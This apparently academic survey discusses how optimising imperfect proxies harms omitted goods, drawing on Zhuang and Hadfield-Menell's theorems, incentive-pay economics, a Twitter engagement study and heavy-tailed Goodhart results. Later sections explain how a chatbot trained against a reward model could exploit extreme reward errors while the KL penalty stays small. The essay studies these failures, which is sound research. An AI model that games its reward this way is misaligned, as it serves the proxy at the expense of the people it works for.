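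The recommender does not strictly meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, though they describe it as another example that does. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The machine would therefore stop at zero even without a lower bound, and V would never end below 14.1.

They also give simpler conditions that guarantee compactness. Each good's sensitivity must never rise as the good increases and must fall towards zero, the cost of an extra unit must never approach zero, and V and the cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per good. The reviewer who recommended linear values called that last requirement "an incredibly strong assumption".

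### A straight budget

Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where V is x + 2y and the budget requires x + y to be at most 5. If we ignore the lower bounds, we can keep lowering x by two units and raising y by one. V never changes and the state stays within the budget, so the set of affordable states worth at least as much as the starting state is unbounded.

If neither good can fall below zero, maximising y leads to (0, 5), where V is 10. This is the best feasible state, so a proxy that leaves out x does no harm. Maximising x leads to (5, 0), where V is 5, the lowest value on the frontier. If y could fall to −10, maximising x would lead to (15, −10), where V is −5, and lowering the bound on y further would reduce V without limit. Even with the same linear value and budget, the harm therefore depends on which good the proxy leaves out and how far that good can fall.

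The theorem concerns every subset proxy at once, so a single harmless one is enough to make compactness fail. When both V and the budget are linear, there is always a harmless proxy. It tracks the good that gives the most value per unit of budget, so optimising it sends resources where they do the most good. But people who choose a proxy because it is easy to measure may choose a harmful one instead.

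### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts that omitted goods fall to their lower bounds, but he thinks compactness is the wrong test of whether this is harmful. He considers it too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The condition is too weak because a high lower bound can protect people even when it holds. In the happiness and beauty example, if the world starts at (3, 3), where V is 6, maximising happiness leads to (4.25, 0), and V falls to 4.25. But if the world starts at (2, 2), where V is 4, maximising happiness makes things slightly better. The proxy, the budget and the function V are the same in both cases, and V can't fall below 4.25 in either because beauty cannot go below zero.

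Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low lower bound as a second requirement. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to an earlier version of their paper, mentions only compactness as the key criterion. How much the lower bound matters depends on the good. A department can't publish fewer than zero papers, but pain can get much worse than it is now.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it fails for any V with a floor. Neth's example applies an S-shaped curve to x + y, which keeps V between 0 and 1. The curve preserves the ranking of states, so the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and optimising the proxy still moves people from there to (4.25, 0). He adds that there are independent reasons to limit V, because unlimited values cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

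### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth prefers the two conditions mentioned earlier that depend only on ranking. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires every best feasible state to keep at least one omitted good above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted goods at their lower bounds, so if Minimal Balance holds, it can't lead to a best state.

To support the condition, he imagines the goods as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, some of them unrepresented. A good bargain would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. He says this fits formal models of bargaining, and cites John Nash's. But Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, which treats those gains as complementary goods. If value is linear, the best outcome may well give some goods no resources, as happens to x under the straight budget.

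Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness implies the other. The S-shaped V satisfies Minimal Balance but not compactness. Neth also gives an example that satisfies compactness but not Minimal Balance. He multiplies the x term in the budget constraint by eight, so that 2^(x+3) + 2^y must be at most 20, and sets V to x + 2y. The best feasible state is then about (0, 3.58), and optimising a proxy that includes only y leads to it.

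Maximising a faulty proxy can still improve a world that isn't at its best. The stricter condition, Actual Balance, therefore requires today's state to be better than every feasible state in which some particular omitted good is at its lower bound. If this holds, maximising the proxy must leave people worse off than they are now. In the example of happiness and beauty, the condition holds if the world starts at (3, 3) but not if it starts at (2, 2).

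He gives the example of a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. The department might gain from publishing many more papers that were each slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance, the department would be doing worse research than it does today, however many it published.

Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be when a proxy leaves out several goods. The recommender whose V fell from 16 to 14.1 fails the condition, because V could still reach 17.3 with no diversity, or with no well-being, if the budget were spent equally on the other three goods. The proxy does harm because it eliminates both diversity and well-being. The condition only needs to require that today's state is better than every feasible state in which all the omitted goods are at their lower bounds.

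Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, and he mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove something before you know why it is there. This reasoning is more convincing for an institution that works tolerably well than for a wasteful one. Once we know that optimising the proxy minimises the omitted goods, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the result is bad, so the main task is to show that Actual Balance holds in a particular case.

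### Measuring the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimising a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the V of the best feasible state minus the V of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss is today's V minus the V of the state where the proxy is highest. The table shows both losses for the proxy that counts only happiness.

| Starting state | V at the start | V where the proxy is highest | Best feasible V | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
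|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Neth reasons that measuring and maximising true value is better than maximising the proxy if it means giving up no more than the ideal proxy loss, here 2.40 points. But people can also do nothing. From (3, 3), doing nothing is worth 6 points, so the better measurement is worth giving up at most 0.64 points. From (2, 2), maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, so the limit is the full 2.40 points.

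Unlike the balance conditions, both measures depend on the numerical scale of V. If V is x + y, maximising the proxy loses 36% of the best feasible value. Under the S-shaped version, the loss is little more than 1%, because V is 0.999 at the best state and 0.986 where the proxy is highest. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but someone who believes value levels off in this way has much less reason to improve the proxy.

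### Proxies that count every good

Adding the missing goods to the proxy doesn't remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to trade-off proxies and proves that, if the feasible set is bounded, such a proxy can have its maximum at any point on the Pareto frontier. In the paper's example of a machine that runs a restaurant, some proxies that rise with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction are highest where the machine serves as many meals as possible and no customer is satisfied.

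They also give a linear case, in which V is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, and note that the result depends on the feasible set. If a + b can be at most 10 and neither good can be negative, maximising the proxy gives (0, 10), where V is 10 out of a possible 20. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, it gives about (4.5, 8.9), where V is 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. A curved feasible set therefore makes wrong weights less harmful, although it makes leaving out a good more harmful.

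A trade-off proxy can bring V to its lowest feasible value only if the feasible set includes a state that no other state matches or beats on every good, and that doesn't match or beat any other state on every good. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural. It can't happen in the recommender, because a state with all four goods at zero is feasible and worse than every state on the frontier. At worst, a trade-off proxy there puts the whole budget into one good, which yields half the best total.

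### Speed, likelihood and reach

These theorems all describe where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. In the recommender, V fell back to its starting level only when the proxy reached 14, or 99% of its maximum. A company that stopped at 95% would still have been better off than when it started. Neth acknowledges that short-run results would need stronger assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds. He still thinks the long run matters, because people shouldn't assume they will die before the proxy fails.

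The model lets the machine improve the proxy by any route, including very wasteful ones. It could destroy a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a good that the proxy counts, so no running time is guaranteed to be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine wastes nothing, the first small improvements in the proxy also raise V, provided the proxy counts the goods with the highest sensitivity and values them correctly at the starting point. The recommender's proxy begins this way, with sensitivities of 0.5 for the goods it counts and 0.07 for the others. The guarantee applies only near the starting point, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the world changes.

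The machine must also be able to reach any state the budget allows. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected to this assumption in 2020, arguing that engineers build systems for limited tasks and test their objectives before using them. A system that can affect only a few goods can't drive all the others to their lower bounds. Neth agrees that a lack of control could prevent the harm, as could events unrelated to the optimisation, but he thinks it unwise to rely on either.

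The results for subset proxies apply to every proxy that leaves out a good, but Cross and colleagues prove only that dangerous trade-off proxies exist. They point out that estimating the risk would require an account of which proxies training tends to produce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether scenarios like the one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* are easy to avoid. In their own model, the true goal, the proxy and the environment are all uncertain. They find conditions under which a machine with no information about its environment does little harm, while a very capable one produces disastrous results on average unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. Under those conditions, limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount prevents the disaster and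 produces valuable results.

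## The case that most proxies serve well enough

Optimists about proxies accept the proof that maximising a subset proxy drives every omitted good to its lower bound, but they dispute its premise that an agent can vary each good freely within a budget. They think most agents are already too limited to do this. A school that chases test scores, for example, can hire teachers, change the timetable and buy books, but each of these affects many goods at once.

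### Goods that are hard to pull apart

An agent can change the world only through its actions, and it usually has far fewer actions available than there are goods to affect. Goods therefore tend to rise and fall together among the states that are easy to reach. For example, a teacher who gets a class to read more raises its test scores, and probably also its vocabulary and curiosity. The more goods a proxy counts, the harder it is to raise all of them without also raising the ones it leaves out.

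Raising one good without raising others takes skill, so a more capable agent needs a better proxy. Suppose V is x + y, where x is tested knowledge and y is everything else. A school can adopt one of three policies, and it uses x + wy as its proxy. The correct weight w is 1, but the school may use a lower one.

| Policy | Change in x | Change in y | Change in V | Change in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
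| Better lessons | +2 | +1 | +3 | 2 + w |
| Drilling on old papers | +3 | −2 | +1 | 3 − 2w |
| Teaching only the predicted questions | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 − 5w |

A school that only knows how to improve its lessons will do so even if w is zero. Once it learns to drill, w must be above one third for it to keep choosing better lessons. Once it can predict the questions, w must be above one half. At each level of skill, a proxy with a small enough error leads the school to the same policy as the correct goal would, but the tolerable error shrinks as the school becomes more skilled. Because V is linear throughout, the tolerable error depends on what the school can do, not on any non-linearity in its values.

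Some critics of the theorems go further than the NeurIPS reviewers who questioned the assumption of steady increase. They object that the model has proxy failure built in, because trade-offs are unavoidable if every good always uses up resources. They think a fairer test would start with a realistic setting and then check whether proxies fail there. In their view, the theorems usefully make an intuition precise but are poor evidence about how often proxies fail.

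This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but goods can suffer even when they don't compete for resources. An agent that ignores a good will set it at whatever level is convenient. A school that takes no account of its pupils' sleep may start lessons at seven because that suits the bus company, even though it has no wish to reduce their sleep. The states that satisfy a proxy include the ones people want and many others, and an optimiser will choose whichever are easiest to reach and maintain.

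### A race between skill and measurement

Proxies can also improve. If AI systems learn their goals from people's feedback, progress in AI may make them better at learning what people want as well as at pursuing it. Optimising the learned proxy is safe as long as its error does not exceed the tolerable error. A school that has learnt a weight of 0.4 is safe when it discovers drilling. It is no longer safe when it discovers how to predict the questions, unless it has learnt a higher weight by then, such as 0.6.

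The argument does not guarantee that learning will improve the proxy fast enough as AI systems become more skilled. That depends on how narrow the margin for error is at each level of skill, whether people can judge finished work well enough to correct the proxy, and whether learning methods tend to find the right goal when the feedback fits several. Other safety work, such as penalising large side effects, could widen the margin.

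Markets offer some evidence about the margin. The air conditioner market, for example, optimises with limited skill for profit, customer ratings and good reviews. If companies already sell machines that fully informed buyers would reject, the margin is narrow even at modest levels of skill.

A pessimist might reply that the burden of proof is on the optimist, because the race can go badly in many more ways than it can go well. But counting the ways doesn't show how likely each one is, and people do discard proxies that work badly. Experience with schools and markets may still be a poor guide to AI. Neth points out that developers often train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, which will probably increase, and that a failure matters more in a system that operates across the whole planet.

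### Gains from trade

Armstrong is also optimistic because one option may serve several goals at once. He adds squares to his robot's world, each giving some reward under both candidate reward functions. The robot then goes to one of these squares and stays there, even though it still can't determine which reward function is correct.

Suppose the payoffs per turn are as follows, and the robot again thinks the left reward is 50.1% likely to be correct.

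| Square | Points if left is correct | Points if right is correct | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Shared, favouring left | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7002 |
| Shared, favouring right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6998 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |

Over 100 turns, the robot now earns 80 points if the left reward is correct and 60 if the right one is. Without the shared squares, it earned 100 or nothing. It would prefer the original left square only if it were more than 75% sure that the left reward was correct. The shared squares make the frontier bulge outwards, so a small error in the robot's probabilities loses it few points.

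Antagonistic rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose no squares are shared, and each turn in a reward square earns a point under one reward and loses a point under the other. The robot still settles on the left, for an expected gain of only 0.2 points over 100 turns, and ends with either 100 points or minus 100. Armstrong notes that an agent with either reward would still agree to this policy beforehand. His example is the conflict between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which can favour a world with nobody in it. He thinks such conflicts are especially important if the future could contain fates worse than extinction.

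A reader suggested that limited resources would often create the same kind of conflict. Armstrong disagreed, because people compete for resources in most of the economy and still gain from trade. He distinguishes mild conflict, where raising one reward makes the other harder to raise, from severe conflict, where raising one lowers the other. Diminishing returns can soften mild conflict but can't resolve severe conflict. Friendship and fun are at worst in mild conflict, since an evening with friends usually provides both.

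Gains from trade protect people more reliably when a proxy gives their values the wrong weights than when it omits some of them. If the robot's goal included only the left reward, the robot would choose the left square, which yields 1 of that reward instead of 0.8, but none of the right reward.

### How hard to push a measure

Economists who study pay have worked out how much good an imperfect measure can do. In a standard model, an employee divides effort among several activities, and the employer ties a bonus to a measure of performance because nobody can verify the employee's full contribution. Gibbons and Kaplan credit the basic version to the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (2015). Gibbons works through the case of two activities in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001).

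Let a be the list of efforts, f the value that a unit of each activity contributes, and g the amount it adds to the measure. The total contribution is f·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its value per unit, and the measure is likewise g·a. The burden of effort on the employee is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

If the bonus pays b for each point on the measure, the employee maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|² by choosing a = bg. Net value, the contribution minus the cost of the effort, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². The wage doesn't appear because it only moves money from one party to the other.

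Suppose a teacher has two equally valuable activities, so f = (1, 1), but the tests measure only the first, so g = (1, 0). The last column shows what would happen if the tests measured both.

| Bonus rate b | Contribution | Cost of effort | Net value | Net value if the measure counts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

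At the best bonus rate, the incomplete measure yields half the greatest possible net value. The gains disappear at twice that rate, and at higher rates people would be better off with no bonus.

In general, the best bonus rate is (f·g)/|g|², which Gibbons splits into scaling and alignment. Scaling means that if a little effort moves the measure a lot, the bonus per point should be small. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between f and g. The formula implies that the best rate achieves a share of the possible net value equal to the square of that cosine. The share is half at 45 degrees (the teacher's case), a quarter at 60 and zero at 90.

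This supports a large part of the optimists' case. A measure can leave out half of what matters and still do good, as long as it rewards valuable activities on balance and nobody optimises it too hard. At half the best rate, people still get three quarters of the benefit.

At high bonus rates, however, net value falls because the teacher works too hard, not because of what the measure omits. The teacher's contribution keeps rising with the bonus, the untested activity stays at zero throughout, and at a rate of 3 the complete measure does twice as much damage as the incomplete one. Both measures do leave out the teacher's rest, if we count that as a good. The contribution is linear in effort but the cost of effort is not, so this is another case in which curved costs produce harm without curved values.

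Alignment also differs from correlation. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which may move together because both follow the business cycle. A bonus based on earnings would still encourage managers to neglect the long term, which matters to the share price. He attributes the point to George Baker, whose later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure.

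The same distinction weakens the argument that it is hard to raise one good without raising the others. Test scores and later success may be correlated because both depend on a pupil's home life, in which case raising the scores need not improve later success. The argument depends on whether the actions that raise the proxy also raise the other goods.

Bonus schemes have failed at some firms and worked at others. Gibbons describes how Sears, the American retailer, paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its repair shops in the state. When a firm that fitted car windscreens replaced salaries with pay for each windscreen, output rose because people worked harder and because the scheme attracted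 workers who did well under it. Gibbons regards this success as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

### When activities compete for attention

In Gibbons's model, working harder at one activity doesn't make the other more tiring. He acknowledges that this leaves out the potentially important case in which activities compete for attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers that case, using the example of a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they can't. The teacher does some of both even without a bonus.

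Suppose that a unit of either activity is worth 1, that each becomes more tiring at the same rate, and that the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on basic skills then reduces to 1 − k, where k is the amount by which a unit of work on basic skills raises the cost of the next unit of work on thinking. If k is 0.5, the activities crowd each other out and the best bonus is 0.5. As k approaches 1, the best bonus falls to zero. But if k is −0.5, the activities help each other and the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than a unit of basic skills is worth, because each extra unit leads the teacher to do half a unit more work on thinking. People can therefore reward a measure more strongly when the activities involved reinforce each other.

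In another of their examples, even weak optimisation of the proxy fails completely. A building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and care over details, which the client can't. The contractor can shift attention freely between the two, but the job is worth nothing to the client without some attention to the unmeasured qualities. With no bonus, the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the client asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to neglect everything else and makes the job worthless, so the best bonus is zero.

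This harm depends on value being non-linear. If an hour on either activity were always worth the same, the client would lose nothing when the contractor moved hours to speed, and a bonus that led the contractor to work longer could be worthwhile. But when effort moves freely and one activity is essential, even light optimisation can do great harm. The optimists' advice to optimise moderately works best when effort is hard to shift or the goods are close substitutes.

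Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often also check quality carefully. In fast food, franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Unlike franchisees, these managers have no stake in the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong bonus on current sales could lead them to neglect it.

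These examples suggest that many proxies do little harm because the people who use them know they are imperfect. Employers tie little pay to a poor measure, or combine it with their own judgement. Gibbons and Kaplan describe managers who give formal measures informal weights, which they can vary to reflect things no auditor could check. A machine that simply maximises the measure does not apply any such judgement.

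### An engagement ranking in use

Social media provides a test of whether goods that usually occur together still do when a company optimises hard for one of them. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by each user's predicted engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering. Its own experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed that put the newest posts first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, investigated whether the ranking also gave people posts they wanted to see.

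The researchers recruited 806 American users over about two weeks in February 2023 and published their hypotheses and main analysis plan in advance. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, while hiding them from view. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets in random order, without repeats, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

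The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. Differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely the outcomes varied among the newest tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
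| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so optimising for engagement did not reduce their satisfaction to its minimum. It made them a little happier as well as angrier. An optimist would expect this, because the ranking can only reorder posts that other people have written, and people often like the posts that hold their attention.

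But the overall preference was very small, and among political tweets, users preferred those in the chronological feed to those the ranking chose. The two sets of political tweets also differed by 0.75 in the anger their authors expressed. A proxy can therefore look harmless on average while doing badly in one area. The study also compares only two feeds, so it can't show whether users would have preferred a ranking that put less emphasis on engagement.

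Milli and colleagues then tried a different proxy, users' stated preferences. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they selected the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. The share of political tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the increase in one-sidedness. Stated preferences thus improved on engagement, but the researchers had to add the aim of reducing hostility themselves.

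The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about roughly twenty tweets is unlike ordinary scrolling. The study also could not measure how the ranking changes what people write and whom they follow. Over time, the ranking may encourage angrier posts. These would appear in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's harm. However, an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

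## The case that rare large errors decide the outcome

On average, Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement ranking to a feed of the newest posts. But an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence about the options that score highest on a proxy, and someone who optimises hard picks only from those. On the fourth view, the outcome depends mainly on how often the proxy is very wrong, whatever the shape of the value function.

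Supporters of this view write the proxy as a sum:

proxy = V + error

Any proxy can be written as V plus an error, because the error is the difference between the proxy and V. Each option, such as a teaching method or a chatbot's answer, has its own V and its own error. V is a single number, however the goods combine to produce it. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores, and the pressure increases as fewer options qualify.

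### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly very large values become rare. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises, and light otherwise. Power laws have heavy tails, while the normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

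The table compares a bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) with a power law under which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³.

| Level | Chance of exceeding it, bell curve | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 512 |

### Why hard selection follows the heavier tail

Suppose a ministry chooses among a huge number of teaching methods by their effect on test scores, and that V and the error are independent, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. A method with a very high score must have a very high V, a very large error, or a fair amount of both.

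If V and the error both follow the bell curve in the table, a mixture of the two is by far the most likely explanation for a score of 8 or more. The chance that both exceed 4 is about one in a billion, while the chance that V alone exceeds 8 is one in 1.6 quadrillion. Methods that score 8 or more therefore tend to have both a high V and a large error, and raising the required score raises both.

If the error follows the power law instead, one method in 512 has an error above 8. Almost every method that clears a high bar does so because its error is large, while its V is ordinary. As the bar rises further, the average V of the selected methods falls back towards the average for all methods.

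By the same reasoning, the ministry benefits if V follows a power law and the error follows a bell curve, because the top scores then come from methods that really are exceptional. If both follow power laws, a very high score usually comes from one extreme value, not two fairly large ones. The chance that one of them exceeds 20 is 1 in 8,000, while the chance that both exceed 10 is 1 in a million. The extreme value usually comes from whichever of V and the error has the heavier tail.

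In the next table, V follows the bell curve. The errors of the two proxies differ only in their tails. They have the same average and variance, so both proxies have an overall correlation of 0.76 with V.

| Methods selected | Average V, error with a bell curve | Average V, error with a power law |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
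| Top 0.01% | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A ministry that tested both proxies by adopting the top tenth of methods couldn't tell them apart. If it adopted only the top one in ten thousand, one proxy would select excellent methods, and the other would do little better than picking at random.

### Useless and harmful optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of V.

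In the simplest case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. The expected amount by which an exponential error exceeds a threshold is the same for every threshold. Once the bar is high enough, raising it therefore increases the errors of the options that clear it but leaves their distribution of V unchanged. If the error averages 0.1, the average V of these options levels off at about 0.9.

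With a power-law error, average V rises as optimisation increases, then drops sharply and ends at the level it would have had without any optimisation. Suppose the proxy is V plus an error, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and an option needs a proxy score of at least 10 to qualify. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and an option with V = 0 needs one of at least 10, so the better option is about 1.4 times as likely to qualify. If the required score is 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely, so selecting on the proxy barely favours the option with higher V.

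The correlation turns negative because a power-law error above a given amount averages 1.5 times that amount. If an option needs a score above 10 to qualify, one with V = 1 needs an error above 9, which gives it an expected error of 13.5 and an expected score of 14.5. An option with V = 0 needs an error above 10, so its expected score is 15. Worse options therefore tend to score higher among those that qualify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this correlation can be as low as about −0.5.

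They also draw a rough rule from the case where V has a ceiling and the error follows a power law. If the proxy has an overall correlation of 0.9 with V, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends on the ceiling. In the table above, where V has no ceiling, V kept rising well past the rule's limit.

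The problem is less severe with other distributions. If V and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top options falls towards zero extremely slowly. If both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in one of the paper's plots this happens only when people select about one option in four million.

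El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. Their proxy underestimated the drift, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, about 61,100, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any algorithm was about 56,500. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

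### When the error depends on V

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails for subset proxies. If V is x + y and the proxy counts only x, the error is −y. The harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe therefore comes from an error that depends on what the optimiser sacrifices, and it can occur without a heavy tail.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and defines the forms of the law by what happens to V in the limit of optimisation.

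| Form | Proxy as a guide among the top options | V in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays informative | Reaches its highest value |
| Benign | Correlation with V falls to zero | Reaches its highest value |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the highest |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its lowest value |

"Strong" thus means something more severe here than in the earlier paper. When V had a ceiling and the error followed a power law, V fell back to its ordinary average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this result strong, but it is only weak under the later definition.

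Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that Goodhart's law is benign if V and the error follow a joint normal distribution and V varies more than the error, however the two are correlated. Suppose V has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. If they are independent, each extra point on the proxy comes with 0.8 more points of V on average. If they tend to move in opposite directions, with a covariance of −0.2, the figure rises to 0.94, because a high score then requires an even higher V to outweigh the lower error. If they tend to move together, with a covariance of +0.2, it falls to 0.73.

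The condition on the variances matters. If the error has a variance of 4 and a covariance with V of −1.5, the same formula gives a fall in V of a quarter of a point for each point gained on the proxy. So optimisation can be harmful even with light tails if the error varies more than V and tends to be large where V is low.

In one example of the strong form, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors belong to the options with the lowest V. As the proxy rises, V falls to zero, the lowest value it can take. It falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the cases where the error is independent of V suggest. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the result.

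El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the loss can be unlimited when the proxy's error depends on V. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection gets harder, it favours worse and worse options, without limit. Checking the error's average and spread at each level of V would not have revealed the problem.

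Kwa and colleagues construct a milder example in which every tail is light. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy for ordinary ones. Among the options with the highest proxy scores, ordinary ones with inflated scores then outnumber excellent ones, and V levels off at the upper edge of the ordinary range.

### A penalty for straying

In a common method of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. Because that score is a proxy, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's.

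Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model's answers score above x with probability 1/x³. It then gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion times, and those answers score 1,500 on average. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 15, with a divergence of about 0.15. A model that instead gives answers scoring above 100,000 once in every 10,000 answers also gains 15, with a divergence of about 0.002.

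The score can therefore rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the model's answers stay the same, so if the extreme scores are errors, V hardly changes. The score can't rise this way if the tail is light. For example, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 112.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty will more likely raise both the score and the divergence, in which case V might rise too. They also prove that V rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that V and the error are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

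To see which case applies, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score, and the highest they found was 2.24, compared with an ordinary average of 0.33. A chatbot that used this text one time in a hundred would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13.

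This is fairly good evidence against the worst case for those two models, but it isn't proof. Nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors.

### What saturating values would change

None of these theorems covers how V depends on the goods, so it is an inference that curved values make the benign case rarer by thinning out V's upper tail.

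Suppose each option provides an amount w of some resource, and the chance that w exceeds x is 1/x³. If V is w, V has a heavy tail and can compete with heavy-tailed errors. If V is √w, the chance that V exceeds v is 1/v⁶, which is still a power law but with a thinner tail. If V is the natural logarithm of w, that chance falls exponentially, so V no longer has a heavy tail. If V has a ceiling, no option can be good enough to outweigh an enormous error.

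Complementarity has a similar effect. Suppose an option provides two goods in independent amounts, each with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. The average of the two exceeds 10 in about one option in 3,000, but the smaller exceeds 10 in only one in a million, because both amounts must be exceptional at once.

The inference assumes that the error keeps the same distribution when V flattens, which may not be true. If the proxy is income and V is the logarithm of income, the proxy increasingly overstates the value of high incomes, so the error has a heavy tail. But the option with the highest income is still the best one, so choosing it does no harm. A heavy-tailed error is dangerous only if it changes which options rank highest.

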